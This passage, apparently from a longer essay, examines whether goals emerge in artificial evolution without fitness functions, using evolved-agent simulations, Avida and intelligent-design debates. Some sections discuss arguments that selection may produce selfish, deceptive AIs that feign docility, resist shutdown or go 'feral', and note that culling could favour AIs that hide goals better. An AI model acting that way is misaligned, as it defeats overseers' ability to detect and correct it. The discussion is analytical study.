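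Natural selection has no goals, but it produced humans, and if anything has goals, we do. (A few people deny that we do. The ethologist David McFarland thought our belief in our own goals was a delusion produced by natural selection.) So a builder can follow the weak reading of non-agentic emergence, which bans only installed goals, and still violate the strong reading, which also bans goals that evolve.

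It is hard to see how a builder could enforce the strong reading. A builder who removed any individual that started to pursue a goal would be selecting against goals, by a criterion that comes from outside the simulated world just as a fitness function does. Making the creatures too simple to have goals would require knowing how simple is simple enough, and it would disappoint builders like Zare, who hopes that motivation will evolve. Unlike the weak reading, which a builder can follow as a rule, the strong reading is more like a prediction about a particular world, and we can check it only by examining what evolves there.

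### How to tell a goal from a reflex

Watching the creatures is a poor way to check whether they have goals. A marble in a bowl behaves much as Nagel's test requires, and Mayr's test requires finding a program that encodes an endpoint. Animal psychologists have worked on the stricter question of whether an animal acts because it has something like a desire for an outcome.

Okasha describes two criteria for goal-directed behaviour that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson set out in 2001. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food. The first test is to condition the rat to dislike the food. If it keeps pressing, the pressing is only a habit. The second test is to change which action produces the food and see whether the rat learns the new arrangement. Okasha considers the second criterion too strict, since an animal might act on a desire without being able to work out what causes what.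 But he agrees that researchers generally need to intervene, because simple mechanisms can produce behaviour that looks intelligent.

Another intervention hides the goal. *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* describes experiments in which octopuses saw a reward behind a barrier, then had to enter an opaque corridor and choose between two openings at the far end. They couldn't see the reward when they chose, but they succeeded in about three out of four trials.

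An experiment that hid the goal also bears on the *Portia* spider, which Okasha uses as a warning because, on the account he follows, its detours come from a rule about horizontal lines and not from a plan. The experiment, which Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020) review in *Arthropod Intelligence?*, makes this less certain. Each spider started on top of a tower, from which it could see two boxes, one containing lures made from prey spiders and the other containing pieces of leaf. To reach the lures, the spider had to climb down and walk directly away from them to the start of the right walkway. After it left the top of the tower, the experimenters removed the lures and the leaves, but 251 spiders still chose the correct walkway and only 15 chose the wrong one. Each spider had one trial and no training. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* reports a similar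 experiment on fifteen species of jumping spider, all of which did significantly better than chance.

A rule about what is in view can't fully explain these choices, because the prey was no longer in view. The spiders must have remembered something from the top of the tower, but perhaps only where to begin walking rather than a plan. In the experiment on fifteen species, they seemed intent on the start of the correct path as they climbed down. To test whether the spiders were pursuing the prey itself, experimenters could let some of them watch the lures disappear before setting off. A spider that still made the whole journey would be acting more from habit than in pursuit of a goal.

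So *Portia* looks like a planner in some experiments and like a creature of reflex in others. Evolved programs can mislead us in the same way, but their builders can run an experiment many times and inspect every part of the program.

### Foragers without a reward

The largest experiments of this kind come from a group centred on Harvard's Kempner Institute. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, 2025) evolved populations of more than 60,000 agents with no reward and no learning objective. Aaron Walsman, who led the project, told John (*What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, 2026) that "the only way an agent changes is through mutation".

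The agents live on a grid and need water, energy and biomass, the material of their bodies. Every action uses water and energy. An agent with enough spare resources can make a mutated copy of itself. It dies when its health runs out, whether from lack of resources, an attack by another agent, or old age. A small neural network chooses each action. The network has no memory and its weights stay fixed for the agent's life, so the agent's behaviour depends only on what it senses at that moment and on chance.

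On one map, a beach, the agents needed water from the sea but could find biomass on land. In a typical run where they had no compass, those that started on land soon died of thirst, while those in the sea multiplied. Now and then one wandered ashore, failed to find its way back and died. Its biomass stayed on the beach, so the sea gradually ran out of biomass. After 125,000 steps nearly all of it was on land, and the last agent died around step 185,000.

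When the agents could sense which way they were facing, the run began in the same way. But at around 150,000 steps, some of them started walking inland to eat and returning to the sea to drink, and by 200,000 steps they had cleared the beach. Bejjani and colleagues call this "mining", and count it as having begun when the biomass on land falls by at least 10% from its peak. They ran each condition four times, for up to two million steps:

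| Squares along each side | Mining, with compass | Mining, without compass | Extinct, with compass | Extinct, without compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 64 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

A further 192 runs gave a better estimate of both effects. Populations with a compass discovered mining about 35 times as fast as those without one, and populations in worlds of 512 by 512 squares discovered it about 6 times as fast as those in worlds of 128 by 128. Large worlds have an advantage beyond having more agents to try things out. Bejjani and colleagues compared four large worlds with 64 small ones that had the same total area and total number of starting agents. Mining evolved in all four large worlds, while many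 of the small ones died out. Walsman's explanation is that an early setback is less likely to wipe out a larger population.

This makes testing a small version first an unreliable way to satisfy the strong reading. Even if nothing purposive evolves in a small world, something purposive may evolve when the builder makes the world bigger or adds a sensor.

But the miners' trips may not be purposive in any demanding sense, because an agent could make them by following two simple rules, such as "if you are short of water, walk towards the sea side of the map" and "if you have plenty, walk the other way". Results from other maps fit this explanation. Agents with a compass learned to mine in every run on an island and on an isthmus, where walking straight east or west always leads to water. They did so in three of four runs beside a channel and two of four around a lake, where no such rule works.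 There were few runs, but Bejjani and colleagues suspect that this explains the difference.

We could test the miners by refilling an agent's water while it is on its way to the sea. If it turns round and goes back to eating, its behaviour depends on whether it needs water, which roughly meets Dickinson's first criterion. Passing would be less impressive than it is for a rat, because the agent's network receives its water level directly and a reflex that switches on when the level is low would be enough.

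A more revealing test would be to move the agent to a beach where the sea is on the opposite side and see what it does after a long walk without finding water. We should expect it to set off in the wrong direction, but that alone would prove little, since a sailor with a faulty compass would do the same while still wanting to reach port. The sailor will eventually suspect the compass, but the agent has no memory of the walk and cannot learn, so at best its falling water level might set off some other reflex. For the same reasons, it can't meet Dickinson's second criterion, and it would probably fail a test like *Portia*'s unless it could use the direction it was facing as a reminder.

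Okasha's own test, whether an inner state represents the goal, is harder to apply because researchers would have to examine the inner workings of the agents' networks. A network might compare the agent's water level with a threshold in its weights, and one could say that this threshold represents the goal of having enough water, much as a thermostat's setting represents a temperature. If a thermostat has a goal, the miners may well have one too, though it doesn't seem to be the kind a person has when looking for a drink.

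### Fighting in the dark

In a world that was all ocean, Bejjani and colleagues let agents attack each other and let some populations see the 7 by 7 block of squares around them. In the largest worlds, sighted agents attacked on about 1.5% of steps and killed about 0.73 agents per attack, while agents without sight attacked on about 6.5% of steps and killed 0.24 per attack. An agent can eat what a dead one leaves behind, so the sighted agents look very much like predators.

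But the kill rate alone would have been misleading. In one medium-sized world, a population without sight killed 1.07 agents per attack, more than any sighted population. An attack kills every agent in a block of nine squares, and agents without sight sometimes gathered in dense clusters, where an agent can kill efficiently without aiming. Spreading the agents out would presumably expose this, because the kill rate should collapse for agents without sight and fall much less for sighted ones.

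Even then we would know only that the sighted agents respond to the sight of others. They might be hunting for food, or they might strike at any coloured square in front of them. Since colour is an inherited trait in this world, researchers could recolour the victims to learn which cue triggers an attack. They could also fill an attacker's stomach and see whether it still attacks and, if so, whether it eats what it kills. A well-fed agent that went on killing at the same rate would not be killing out of hunger, although its ancestors might have left more offspring because they ate their victims.

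### Survivors in video games

Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, had already tried selection by survival on familiar video games and robot tasks. Their organisms are small neural networks that live in a row of cells. At every step, each organism has some chance of putting a mutated copy of itself into an empty neighbouring cell. An organism disappears if it meets the condition that Schmidgall and Hays chose to count as death in that game. The organisms receive no reward, but those that survive longer make more copies.

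In the simplest task, an organism moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it, and dies if the pole tips too far. The first 200 organisms lasted about 100 steps on average. After about 300 organisms, one appeared that never dropped the pole, and its descendants soon filled the row. Balancing the pole is a fairly good case of persistence in Nagel's sense. It is also more interesting than the marble returning to the bottom of the bowl, because the organism has to correct for gravity rather than be carried back by it.

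In *Pong*, a simple version of table tennis, an organism dies if the ball gets past its paddle. Early organisms moved the paddle to return the ball. Later ones found a position where they did not need to move, because the computer opponent followed a fixed program and always sent the ball back to the same place. Someone who saw only the score could mistake this for skill at returning the ball. A better test would be to add a little randomness to the opponent's returns. An organism that was trying to keep the ball in play would start moving again, while one that had evolved only to stay in the right place would miss.

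The organisms that played *Space Invaders* look even more cunning. The game ends when the last alien dies, and they shot all the aliens except one, then dodged its fire without killing it. This behavior would have spread whether or not any organism connected the alien's death with its own, because organisms that shot the last alien were removed and made no more copies. Researchers could change the game so that new aliens arrive when the last one dies. If the organisms still spared the last alien no matter how many waves they lived through, they probably never had a reason for sparing it.

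Sometimes an evolved solution looks less purposive than the task seems to require. In one robot task, a jointed arm had to touch a target to obtain energy, and the target then moved elsewhere. The arms evolved to spin rapidly while folding and unfolding, so that they swept over every place where the target could be. When Schmidgall and Hays made movement use up energy, slow and precise reaching evolved instead. If we moved the target in the middle of an attempt, a reaching arm would have to change course, while a spinning arm would eventually hit it without responding to it at all. The arms needed energy in both cases, but they evolved to track the target only when movement used energy up.

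### Agents that inherit likes and fears

In all these experiments, selection acts on what individuals do. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) lets it act on what individuals find rewarding. The simulated prey and predators use reinforcement learning, so each adjusts its behaviour during its life to get more reward. Newborns inherit no behaviour, but they do inherit four numbers that determine how rewarding or unpleasant it is to eat, to move, to see prey and to see predators. These numbers start close to zero and mutate from parent to offspring. Nobody scores these numbers; animals that run out of energy die, and those with plenty are more likely to reproduce.

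Eating became strongly rewarding for both species. In most runs, prey also came to like the sight of other prey, which led them to form groups. Many prey evolved a dislike of seeing predators, which Kanagawa and Doya interpret as a form of fear. This dislike was stronger when the predators were better hunters. But in two of the five main runs, most prey came to like the sight of predators, and those prey also liked each other especially strongly. In another run, the prey split into two lineages after about five million steps, one that relied mainly on keeping together and one that relied more on turning away from predators.

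These animals have a better claim to goals than the miners on the beach. If we swapped the controls for their left and right sides, they would probably learn to steer again, as Dickinson's second criterion requires. They might do worse on the first criterion, because a prey animal gets the same reward for a piece of food whether it is starving or full, so it may keep eating when it doesn't need to.

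However, Kanagawa and Doya did not follow even the weak reading of the rule. They built in learners that seek reward and chose the four things that could be rewarding, so evolution set only how much reward each one gave. Their work shows that survival alone can determine what reward-seeking creatures seek, but not that reward-seeking evolves from nothing. The result may also surprise the builder, since few people would have predicted prey that find the sight of predators rewarding.

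### Whether selection favours selfish AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that the goals AIs evolve are likely to be selfish. He thinks Lewontin's conditions apply to AI systems because they differ from each other, some are more successful than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones into later systems. Natural selection usually produces selfish organisms, and altruism evolves only under special conditions, for example among relatives or between individuals that can return favours. Hendrycks doubts that these conditions will hold between humans and much more capable AIs. He also predicts that competing companies and governments will hand more and more decisions to whichever AIs work best, and he expects those AIs to be deceptive and hungry for power.

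*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on the same argument, calls any trait selfish if it expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs is selfish in this sense, even if it has no interest in its own future. So part of the argument could be correct even if no AI ever had a goal of surviving.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks relies on two meanings of "natural selection". Lewontin's three conditions cover dog breeding as well as life in the wild, so it is easy to show that AI development meets them. But the claim that selection produces selfishness comes from blind selection, where nobody is choosing. Breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs, and people often kill dogs that attack humans or prevent them from breeding. Dog breeding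 meets the same conditions as selection in the wild but produces very different animals.

Boudry and Friederich describe AI systems as domesticated. A common criterion for domestication in biology is that humans control reproduction, which is why some people regard house cats as only partly domesticated. By this standard AI systems are thoroughly domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and replace. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other language models in the wild. The outcome therefore depends on what the breeders want, and domesticated AI can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

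Boudry and Friederich take seriously the possibility that competition could prevent the breeders from getting what they want. They answer that flying and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. These examples support only the conclusion that competition doesn't always reward danger. Plane crashes are easy to notice, and a breeder can only select against what somebody notices. Darwin's unconscious selection, which changes a breed in a direction that no owner chose, is a closer comparison for traits that are harder to see.

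A selfish AI that understood how people were selecting it might also pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich accept this, but object that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so pretence can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good objection to the claim that selection must produce selfishness from nothing. It is less reassuring if a little selfishness can arise in some other way, because people would then remove the obviously selfish AIs and leave the ones that hide it better.

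They do agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision and competed for resources such as computing power and money, they would have "gone feral", like domestic animals that regain control of their own reproduction. Boudry and Friederich expect that many generations of such competition would produce AIs that try to preserve themselves and resist being switched off. (Very intelligent AIs might escape blind selection too, by planning how they wanted their successors to be.)

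### Survival drives by default

The engineer Eric Drexler reaches a similar conclusion by asking what selection acts on. In *The Resource Frame*, an essay substantially revised in January 2026, Drexler points out that an animal that fails to keep itself alive leaves no offspring, so all animal abilities evolved alongside the need to survive. Training a language model, by contrast, adjusts its parameters to make it better at tasks such as predicting text and answering questions, and nothing in these tasks rewards the model for continuing to exist. Developers can copy or change the model, and can run it only when they need it. Drexler therefore expects no basic survival drive by default, and compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals.

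Drexler does not rule out AI systems that pursue survival. Language models learn from text by and about people who want to stay alive, and they can imitate that desire when the situation suggests it. Reinforcement learning, or a design that keeps a goal in place for a long time, could also lead to self-preserving behaviour. And an AI pursuing some other goal may have reason to avoid being switched off, because it could do little to achieve that goal afterwards. Drexler accepts this last argument for systems that actually pursue long-term goals. None of this requires natural selection, so even a perfectly domesticated AI could develop self-preserving behaviour in one of these ways.

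*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) is at most weak evidence against Drexler. The researchers put language models in a simulated world where they could gather energy, without telling them to survive. The models explored over longer distances than agents that moved at random, and the researchers concluded that behaviour relevant to survival had emerged naturally. But the models collected two to three times as much energy when they received the positions of things as coordinates instead of as a map made of text characters, so their foraging depended heavily on how well they could read the map. Foraging better than a random walker is evidence of competence, and the models may have recognized the kind of game they were in. To test for an instinct, researchers would need to see whether the models still looked for energy when it was of no use to the task and interfered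 with what they had been asked to do.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) explains in more detail how survival could give rise to values. A thirsty animal looks for water, while a river does nothing to stop itself drying up. Like the organizational account of function, Heylighen's account starts from the fact that living things have to maintain themselves, which makes some conditions good for them and others bad. He adds an evolutionary step from the psychologist Donald Campbell. An animal that had to wait for natural selection to correct its mistakes would die before it could benefit. Animals have therefore evolved "vicarious selectors", inner mechanisms that reject a bad action before it can kill them. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Mechanisms that evolved later act earlier, so that an animal avoids a thorn bush on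 sight, before it feels the thorns.

The inherited rewards in Kanagawa and Doya's simulation are a simple example of vicarious selectors. An individual can't learn from its own death, so an inborn dislike of predators discourages behavior that death would otherwise eliminate over generations. In a version of the simulation with harmful pits and no predators, no fear of the pits evolved. The pits were stationary and not directly lethal, and Kanagawa and Doya conclude that active hunting was important to the evolution of fear. This suggests that selection by survival gives creatures values only for particular dangers, and perhaps only where an inborn warning helps them more than learning would.

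Heylighen describes an organism's values as aiming at fitness as a whole. But prey that like food, each other's company and in some cases the sight of predators need not have survival as a goal, just as the plankton that follow the light need not. For the same reason, Hendrycks's conclusion doesn't follow immediately even for AIs in the wild. They would avoid the things that had killed others like them, but they might not also come to value their own existence in general.

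Like Drexler, Heylighen thinks that language models lack such inherent values, because they do not have to maintain themselves and because people select them for being useful. He suggests that we could learn how real drives arise by simulating the evolution of systems that do maintain themselves. Researchers who build simulated worlds without a fitness function already do part of this.

### What changes when the objective goes

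Boudry and Friederich, Drexler, and Heylighen all offer reassurance about AI systems that people select for human purposes. Removing the designer's objective weakens that reassurance, because it moves a system from domestication towards blind selection. A user decides which circuits survive in the program that evolves low-pass filters, but the agents in the Kempner worlds reproduce by their own actions, and nobody checks whether their behaviour is desirable.

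Zare wants to avoid human ratings partly because they encourage flattery. Drexler shares this worry, and thinks the main danger from AI is that it will please people in ways that harm them. A system that isn't selected for pleasing people has no reason to flatter them. But if it is selected by survival, it may tend to preserve itself, and it hasn't been selected for leaving people alone.

This doesn't mean the existing worlds are dangerous. The miners are networks with about 22,000 parameters that can only move, eat, rest and reproduce on a grid. They are more like wild animals in an enclosure than feral ones, because they control their own reproduction but cannot leave, and the researchers can end the run at any time. The miners are also unlikely to resist being switched off. Selection has prepared them for thirst, which killed many of their relatives, but switching off the whole world ends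 every lineage at once and so favours none.

That would change if a builder kept the world running and regularly removed individuals that seemed too aggressive or too independent. Selection would then favour any inherited behaviour that made removal less likely. Some lineages might become gentler, while others might only become harder to catch. Enforcing the strong reading this way could therefore produce creatures whose goals were difficult to detect.

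A builder may be able to shape the creatures' behavior without removing any of them. When Bejjani and colleagues halved the damage done by an attack, attacks became much less common and the populations grew larger. They did this to test how sensitive their results were, but a builder who disliked fighting could make the same change. The world would still contain no score or reward, yet the creatures would become more peaceful because the builder wanted them to.

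## Whether the designer's purpose returns through the environment

A common objection to the idea of evolution without purposes is that whoever builds an artificial world decides what its creatures have to do to survive. If the builder makes those decisions for a reason, for example by weakening attacks to get peaceful creatures, then deleting the fitness function has only moved the purpose from the score to the environment.

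Almost any part of a world can affect what survives there. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* points out that Tierra and Avida protect each program's memory from the others, which limits how programs can interact. The genetic language matters too, as the parasites in Tierra showed. When a run ends also affects what researchers find. The miners on the beach appeared after about 150,000 steps, so researchers who stopped at 100,000 would have reported no miners.

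All these decisions affect what evolves. But people affect many things without aiming at them, so we still need to know when a builder's decision carries a purpose into the world.

### Rewards in Avida

Supporters and critics of the objection both often discuss Avida. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) started each Avida population with 3,600 copies of a program that could copy itself but do nothing else. Copying errors produced variants, and each new copy replaced a nearby program. Programs that ran faster usually left more copies.

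A program received running time in proportion to its length, and could multiply that time by performing any of nine logic operations on strings of 32 binary digits. The hardest, EQU, writes a 1 wherever the digits of two strings match and a 0 wherever they differ. The language has only one logic instruction, NAND, which gives 0 if both digits are 1 and 1 otherwise. A program needs at least five NANDs to perform EQU, as well as instructions that read, move and write the strings. The shortest program Lenski and colleagues could write to perform EQU had 19 instructions.

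Performing an operation that needs at least *n* NANDs multiplied a program's speed by 2ⁿ, so the easiest operations doubled it and EQU multiplied it by 32. These factors compounded, so a program that performed all nine operations ran more than 33 million times as fast, for its length, as one that performed none.

Lenski and colleagues then varied which operations earned running time:

| Operations that earned running time | Populations that evolved EQU |
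|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| Only EQU | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tried more genotypes, about 21.5 million on average, compared with 12.2 million when all nine operations were rewarded. EQU evolved at least once under each of the 36 combinations in the middle row, so no particular simpler operation was essential, but the programs needed some simpler operations that were already useful.

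Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to complain that they had "stacked the deck". They replied that evolutionary theory requires complex features to build on simpler ones that are also useful. That is a good answer to the question of whether selection can produce something complex, but it doesn't show that the researchers' purposes were absent. EQU was useful only because they had decided to reward it. Of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU, 20 would have harmed the program without that reward, since most of them damaged other abilities.

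The size of the rewards also matters. In *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, Nelson and Sanford found that no new logic operations evolved in Avida when mutations changed fitness by about 7.5% or less. In the 2003 experiment, even the smallest reward doubled the processor time a program received.

The purpose in Avida is fairly easy to see. The builders wrote a list of rewards, which breaks the rule of non-agentic emergence even on the weak reading. If we deleted the code that checks the programs' answers, programs would no longer get a reward for computing EQU. Avida shows that designers can put their aims into an environment, but not that builders who write no such list have done so.

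Even here, the researchers specified only what the programs should achieve and did not plan how they would get there. The first programs to perform EQU used between 17 and 43 instructions to do so. In one lineage, EQU appeared immediately after a mutation that had cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared, so EQU had depended on it.

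### Objectives that look intrinsic

Lorantos and Spector (2025) offer a less obvious case in *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking*. Lenia is a smooth version of Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules update every cell of a grid according to its neighbours. Some of its patterns hold together, move and grow, rather like small organisms.

Lorantos and Spector selected patterns by three objectives. Distinctiveness favours patterns that differ from the average. Sparsity favours those unlike the patterns already in an archive. Homeostasis favours patterns that stay stable, and they measure it by having a neural network summarize a pattern as a list of numbers at each of *n* time steps:

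*f*₁ = −(1/*n*) Σ |*z*ᵢ − *z̄*|

Here *z*ᵢ is the summary at step *i* and *z̄* is the average summary. A pattern whose summary never changes scores 0, the highest possible value. The program then compares each pattern with those in the archive. One pattern beats another if it is at least as good on all three objectives and better on at least one. Patterns beaten by fewer others rank higher.

Lorantos and Spector call these objectives "intrinsic" because the current state of the system shapes them and there is no predetermined goal. But the selection is extrinsic in Packard's sense, because a program outside the patterns' world ranks them. Their description also fits homeostasis poorly, because the homeostasis formula compares a pattern only with itself at other times.

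The researchers explain why they included homeostasis. Selecting for exploration alone, they write, would produce patterns that "explode or dissipate", and the study would lose its relevance to biology. The reason is sensible, but it is still a purpose. The stable patterns survive because the researchers wanted something lifelike to study.

Adding the other two objectives had small effects. In 50 runs of each method, the patterns on average had 0.73% more mass and varied 0.91% more than when Lorantos and Spector selected for homeostasis alone. Their complexity, estimated by how far a computer could compress them, was 1.06% lower.

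### Measuring the help a search gets

Supporters of intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause explains some features of living things better than natural selection does, have developed the objection furthest. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, try to measure how much help a search receives. Their example is a lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. Eight different guesses have 8 chances in 100,000 of including the right combination. If we learn that every digit is even, only 3,125 combinations remain, and eight guesses have 8 chances in 3,125. If *p* is the chance of success without help and *q* is the chance with it, the "active information" is

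*I*₊ = log₂(*q*/*p*)

The hint makes success 32 times as likely, so its active information is 5 bits. A false hint can make success less likely, and its active information is then negative.

Dembski and Marks rely on the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, which hold that no search method does better than blind guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Dembski and Marks conclude that a method that solves a hard problem must contain information about that problem, and they credit the programmer with supplying it.

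A better search method might avoid this, and *The Search for a Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2010) examines where that method would come from. If searches succeed on average one time in a million, at most one search in a thousand can succeed one time in a thousand or more, because otherwise the average would be higher. If we choose a search at random, we are no more likely to reach the target than if we had guessed.

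Winston Ewert, Dembski and Marks apply this reasoning to Lenski's experiment in a paper that Dembski presents in *Deconstructing Avida* (2009). They call the rewards for simpler operations "stair step active information", and the results from the 50 populations without those rewards support their argument. The ancestor in the 2003 experiment had 50 instructions, of which 35 were copies of a filler instruction that did nothing when the program ran it. They report that this filler also helped, making EQU easier to find than either of two alternatives would have. They want the makers of such simulations to disclose how hard the problem is and what prior knowledge they used, which is good advice whether or not one accepts intelligent design.

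Mind Matters, a site that publishes arguments for intelligent design, concludes more broadly in *Can computers simply evolve greater intelligence?* that if complex programs evolve only in the right environment, somebody must design that environment. Avida's makers therefore "merely shift the design to another part of the system", it argues. More recently, in *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, Dembski proposed the conservation of information as a law of nature comparable to the second law of thermodynamics. On this view, a search can only redistribute existing information.

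Much of this is right about Avida. The broader conclusion depends on the further premise that an environment can help evolution only if somebody designed it to.

### Structure that nobody chose

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2005) attacks that premise in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*, a reply to an earlier book by Dembski. He compares the basic theorem to looking for the ace of spades in a shuffled, face-down deck. No order of turning over the cards is better than any other, because seeing one card doesn't help us work out where the ace is.

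The theorem averages over every way of assigning fitnesses to DNA sequences, which is equivalent to giving each sequence a random fitness, independently of the others. If real fitnesses were like this, changing a single letter of your DNA would be as bad as replacing all of it with random letters. Since everyone is born with some mutations, we would all be dead. In reality, similar sequences tend to have similar fitnesses, which lets evolution find improvements by small steps.

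According to Häggström, Dembski argues that either fitness is random and evolution can't work, or it isn't random and a designer must have arranged it. Häggström rejects the second option because there was never any reason to expect fitness to be random. Similar causes often have similar effects, and ordinary science can usually explain why.

In *Fitness surfaces and searches* (2015), the biologist Joe Felsenstein and the computer scientist Tom English reply to a later version of the argument. They imagine a creature with 1,000 letters of DNA that looks at all 3,000 sequences one mutation away and moves to the fittest, if that one is fitter than its own. One such step is about 3,001 times as likely to reach the fittest of all possible sequences as a single random guess. This gives the creature about 11.6 bits of active information, even if fitness values are assigned to sequences at random.

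That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the creature looks at 3,001 sequences, and 3,001 random guesses would do as well. But it does show that the measure is odd, because by Dembski and Marks's own calculation, repeated guessing adds active information even if nobody designs the target's surroundings.

The more important part of the reply is Felsenstein and English's argument that ordinary physics makes fitness much smoother than chance would. Suppose that each correct letter makes the creature fitter, whatever the other letters are. It will then reach the best sequence from any starting point in at most 1,000 steps, after examining about three million of the roughly 10⁶⁰² possible sequences. Real fitness is not that simple, but most things interact weakly when they are far apart, so two changes often have roughly the effects that each would have alone. Felsenstein and English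 leave to cosmologists the question of whether somebody chose the laws of physics for this reason.

An environment can therefore help evolution even if nobody chose it for that purpose. This answers the argument about nature better than the argument about simulations, since every simulated world has a programmer. But programmers don't choose everything about their worlds. Lenski and colleagues chose to reward EQU, but the fact that a program can build it from five NANDs is a matter of logic and would hold in any world that used those operations.

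The programmer may also be far from knowing the solution to the problem. In *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2*, a discussion of Dembski's recent work on the forum Peaceful Science, a critic recalls an intelligent design supporter who insisted that a genetic algorithm only repeated what its programmer had put into it. The supporter then failed to find the solution that the algorithm had found.

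A deeper problem is that active information measures how much a world favours an outcome, whether or not the builder intended it. If we take the spinning fighters that first dominated Geb as the target, Geb's rules contain active information about them, because those rules made the fighters far more likely than a random choice of creatures would have. It doesn't follow that Channon and Damper wanted creatures that turn in circles. If something else had evolved, we could have taken that as the target and found active information about it too.

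### Whose goals an artificial creature pursues

Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion about artificial life without claiming that anyone designed nature. Popa (2020), in *Artificial Life and ‘Nature’s Purposes’*, asks whether artificial creatures can teach us about autonomy, meaning acting to achieve one's own goals. A butterfly has its colours because similar colours helped its ancestors avoid predators, but Popa argues that an artificial creature behaves as it does because its behaviour serves a research programme. If so, we may learn little from its autonomy except which human goals we have projected onto it.

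Popa's main example is the xenobot, a tiny machine made of living frog cells. Researchers decide what it should do, such as move around or carry something. An evolutionary algorithm designs a suitable body on a computer, and the researchers assemble the cells by hand. When a xenobot carries an object, it is natural to attribute the goal to the researchers. Popa also discusses images that Karl Sims evolved in 1991 by having a person choose the most attractive or interesting ones in each generation.

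These examples support the argument, but Popa extends it to all artificial life because artificial creatures supposedly have no evolutionary history. Tierra's programs do have one. Their copying routines exist because similar routines copied their ancestors. Popa answers a related objection by saying that when a program keeps some virtual creatures and deletes others, the survivors are kept because they meet the programmer's criterion, not because of anything their traits did. That is true of Sims's images but not of the self-copying strings in the primordial soup.

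Popa also warns that artificial creatures that reproduce might still be like domesticated animals, though this wouldn't apply where nobody controls their reproduction. Popa accepts that we could learn more about natural autonomy from creatures that developed behaviour outside the limits of the research programme. We could tell whether they had done so only if we knew what the researchers wanted.

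### Foreseeing a result and wanting it

A dentist who drills a tooth expects it to hurt but isn't trying to cause pain, and would be pleased if the patient felt nothing. Similarly, a builder who makes creatures need water can expect the survivors to be good at finding it without wanting any particular behaviour. If the creatures evolved to get water by eating each other instead, a builder who was only curious would have no reason to object.

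Experimenters can also want to find out whether something happens without wanting it to happen. Bejjani and colleagues were clearly interested in mining, but the extinctions in worlds without a compass were just as useful for answering their question.

The filler instructions in Avida are a good test of this distinction. They helped EQU evolve, but Lenski and colleagues describe them only as instructions that perform no function. If the researchers didn't know the filler would help, they can't have chosen it for that reason. The rewards are different, because the researchers expected EQU to evolve much less often without rewards for the simpler operations, and they removed those rewards to test this.

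Foresight alone doesn't put a purpose into a world, but repeated adjustment gives more reason to suspect one. Suppose that a builder wants predators, and that one in 20 settings of the world produces them. A builder who tries one setting has a 5% chance of success, while one who tries up to 60, stopping when predators appear, has about a 95% chance. The second builder is selecting among worlds, even though no creature in them receives a score.

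Active information is more useful here, because we know where the help came from. Going from 5% to 95% is a little over 4 bits of active information, all of which comes from the builder discarding worlds. Okasha's test for goals gives a similar result. Selection inside each world may contain no representation of a predator, but the builder has one in mind and keeps comparing the worlds with it. If we count the builder's choices as part of the selection process, that process has a goal.

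It still matters how the builder makes the adjustments. A photographer who takes 100 pictures of a gull may exhibit the only one in which it has caught a fish. The photographer's choice explains why visitors see a gull with a fish, but not why the gull caught it. A builder who runs 60 unrelated worlds and keeps one is in a similar position, because the predators would have evolved there even if the other 59 had never existed. A builder who starts each new world from the most promising creatures in the last one is more like a breeder, and this choice helps explain why the creatures are as they are.

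### Would the builder have changed the world?

This suggests a test. For any trait that evolved, we can ask whether the builder would have changed the world if something else had evolved instead. If so, the trait probably comes partly from the builder's purpose. If not, it may be a consequence of the design but not one of its aims.

Whether a trait reflects the designer's purpose depends on how we describe the trait. If no population in Avida had ever evolved EQU, Lenski and colleagues would probably have tried other rewards or written a different paper. But they had no reason to change anything if a program used 40 instructions for EQU instead of 20. By this test, the operation reflects the researchers' purpose, while the method came from evolution. Channon and Damper would presumably have changed Geb if nothing had ever replaced the spinning fighters, because they wanted evolution to continue,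 but that doesn't mean they wanted rebels in particular. In RECLAIM, the test suggests that intelligence was the purpose, since Zare would presumably change the energy equation if the networks thrived without intelligence.

In Lenia, Lorantos and Spector rule out exploding patterns in advance, so stability is one of their purposes. It is harder to judge whether complexity is another. When complexity fell slightly, they took this as a sign of more modular structure and of "avoidance of trivial complexification". If they would also have welcomed a rise, neither result would have made them change the system. That could mean they had no preference, or that they would have found a way to count either result as a success.

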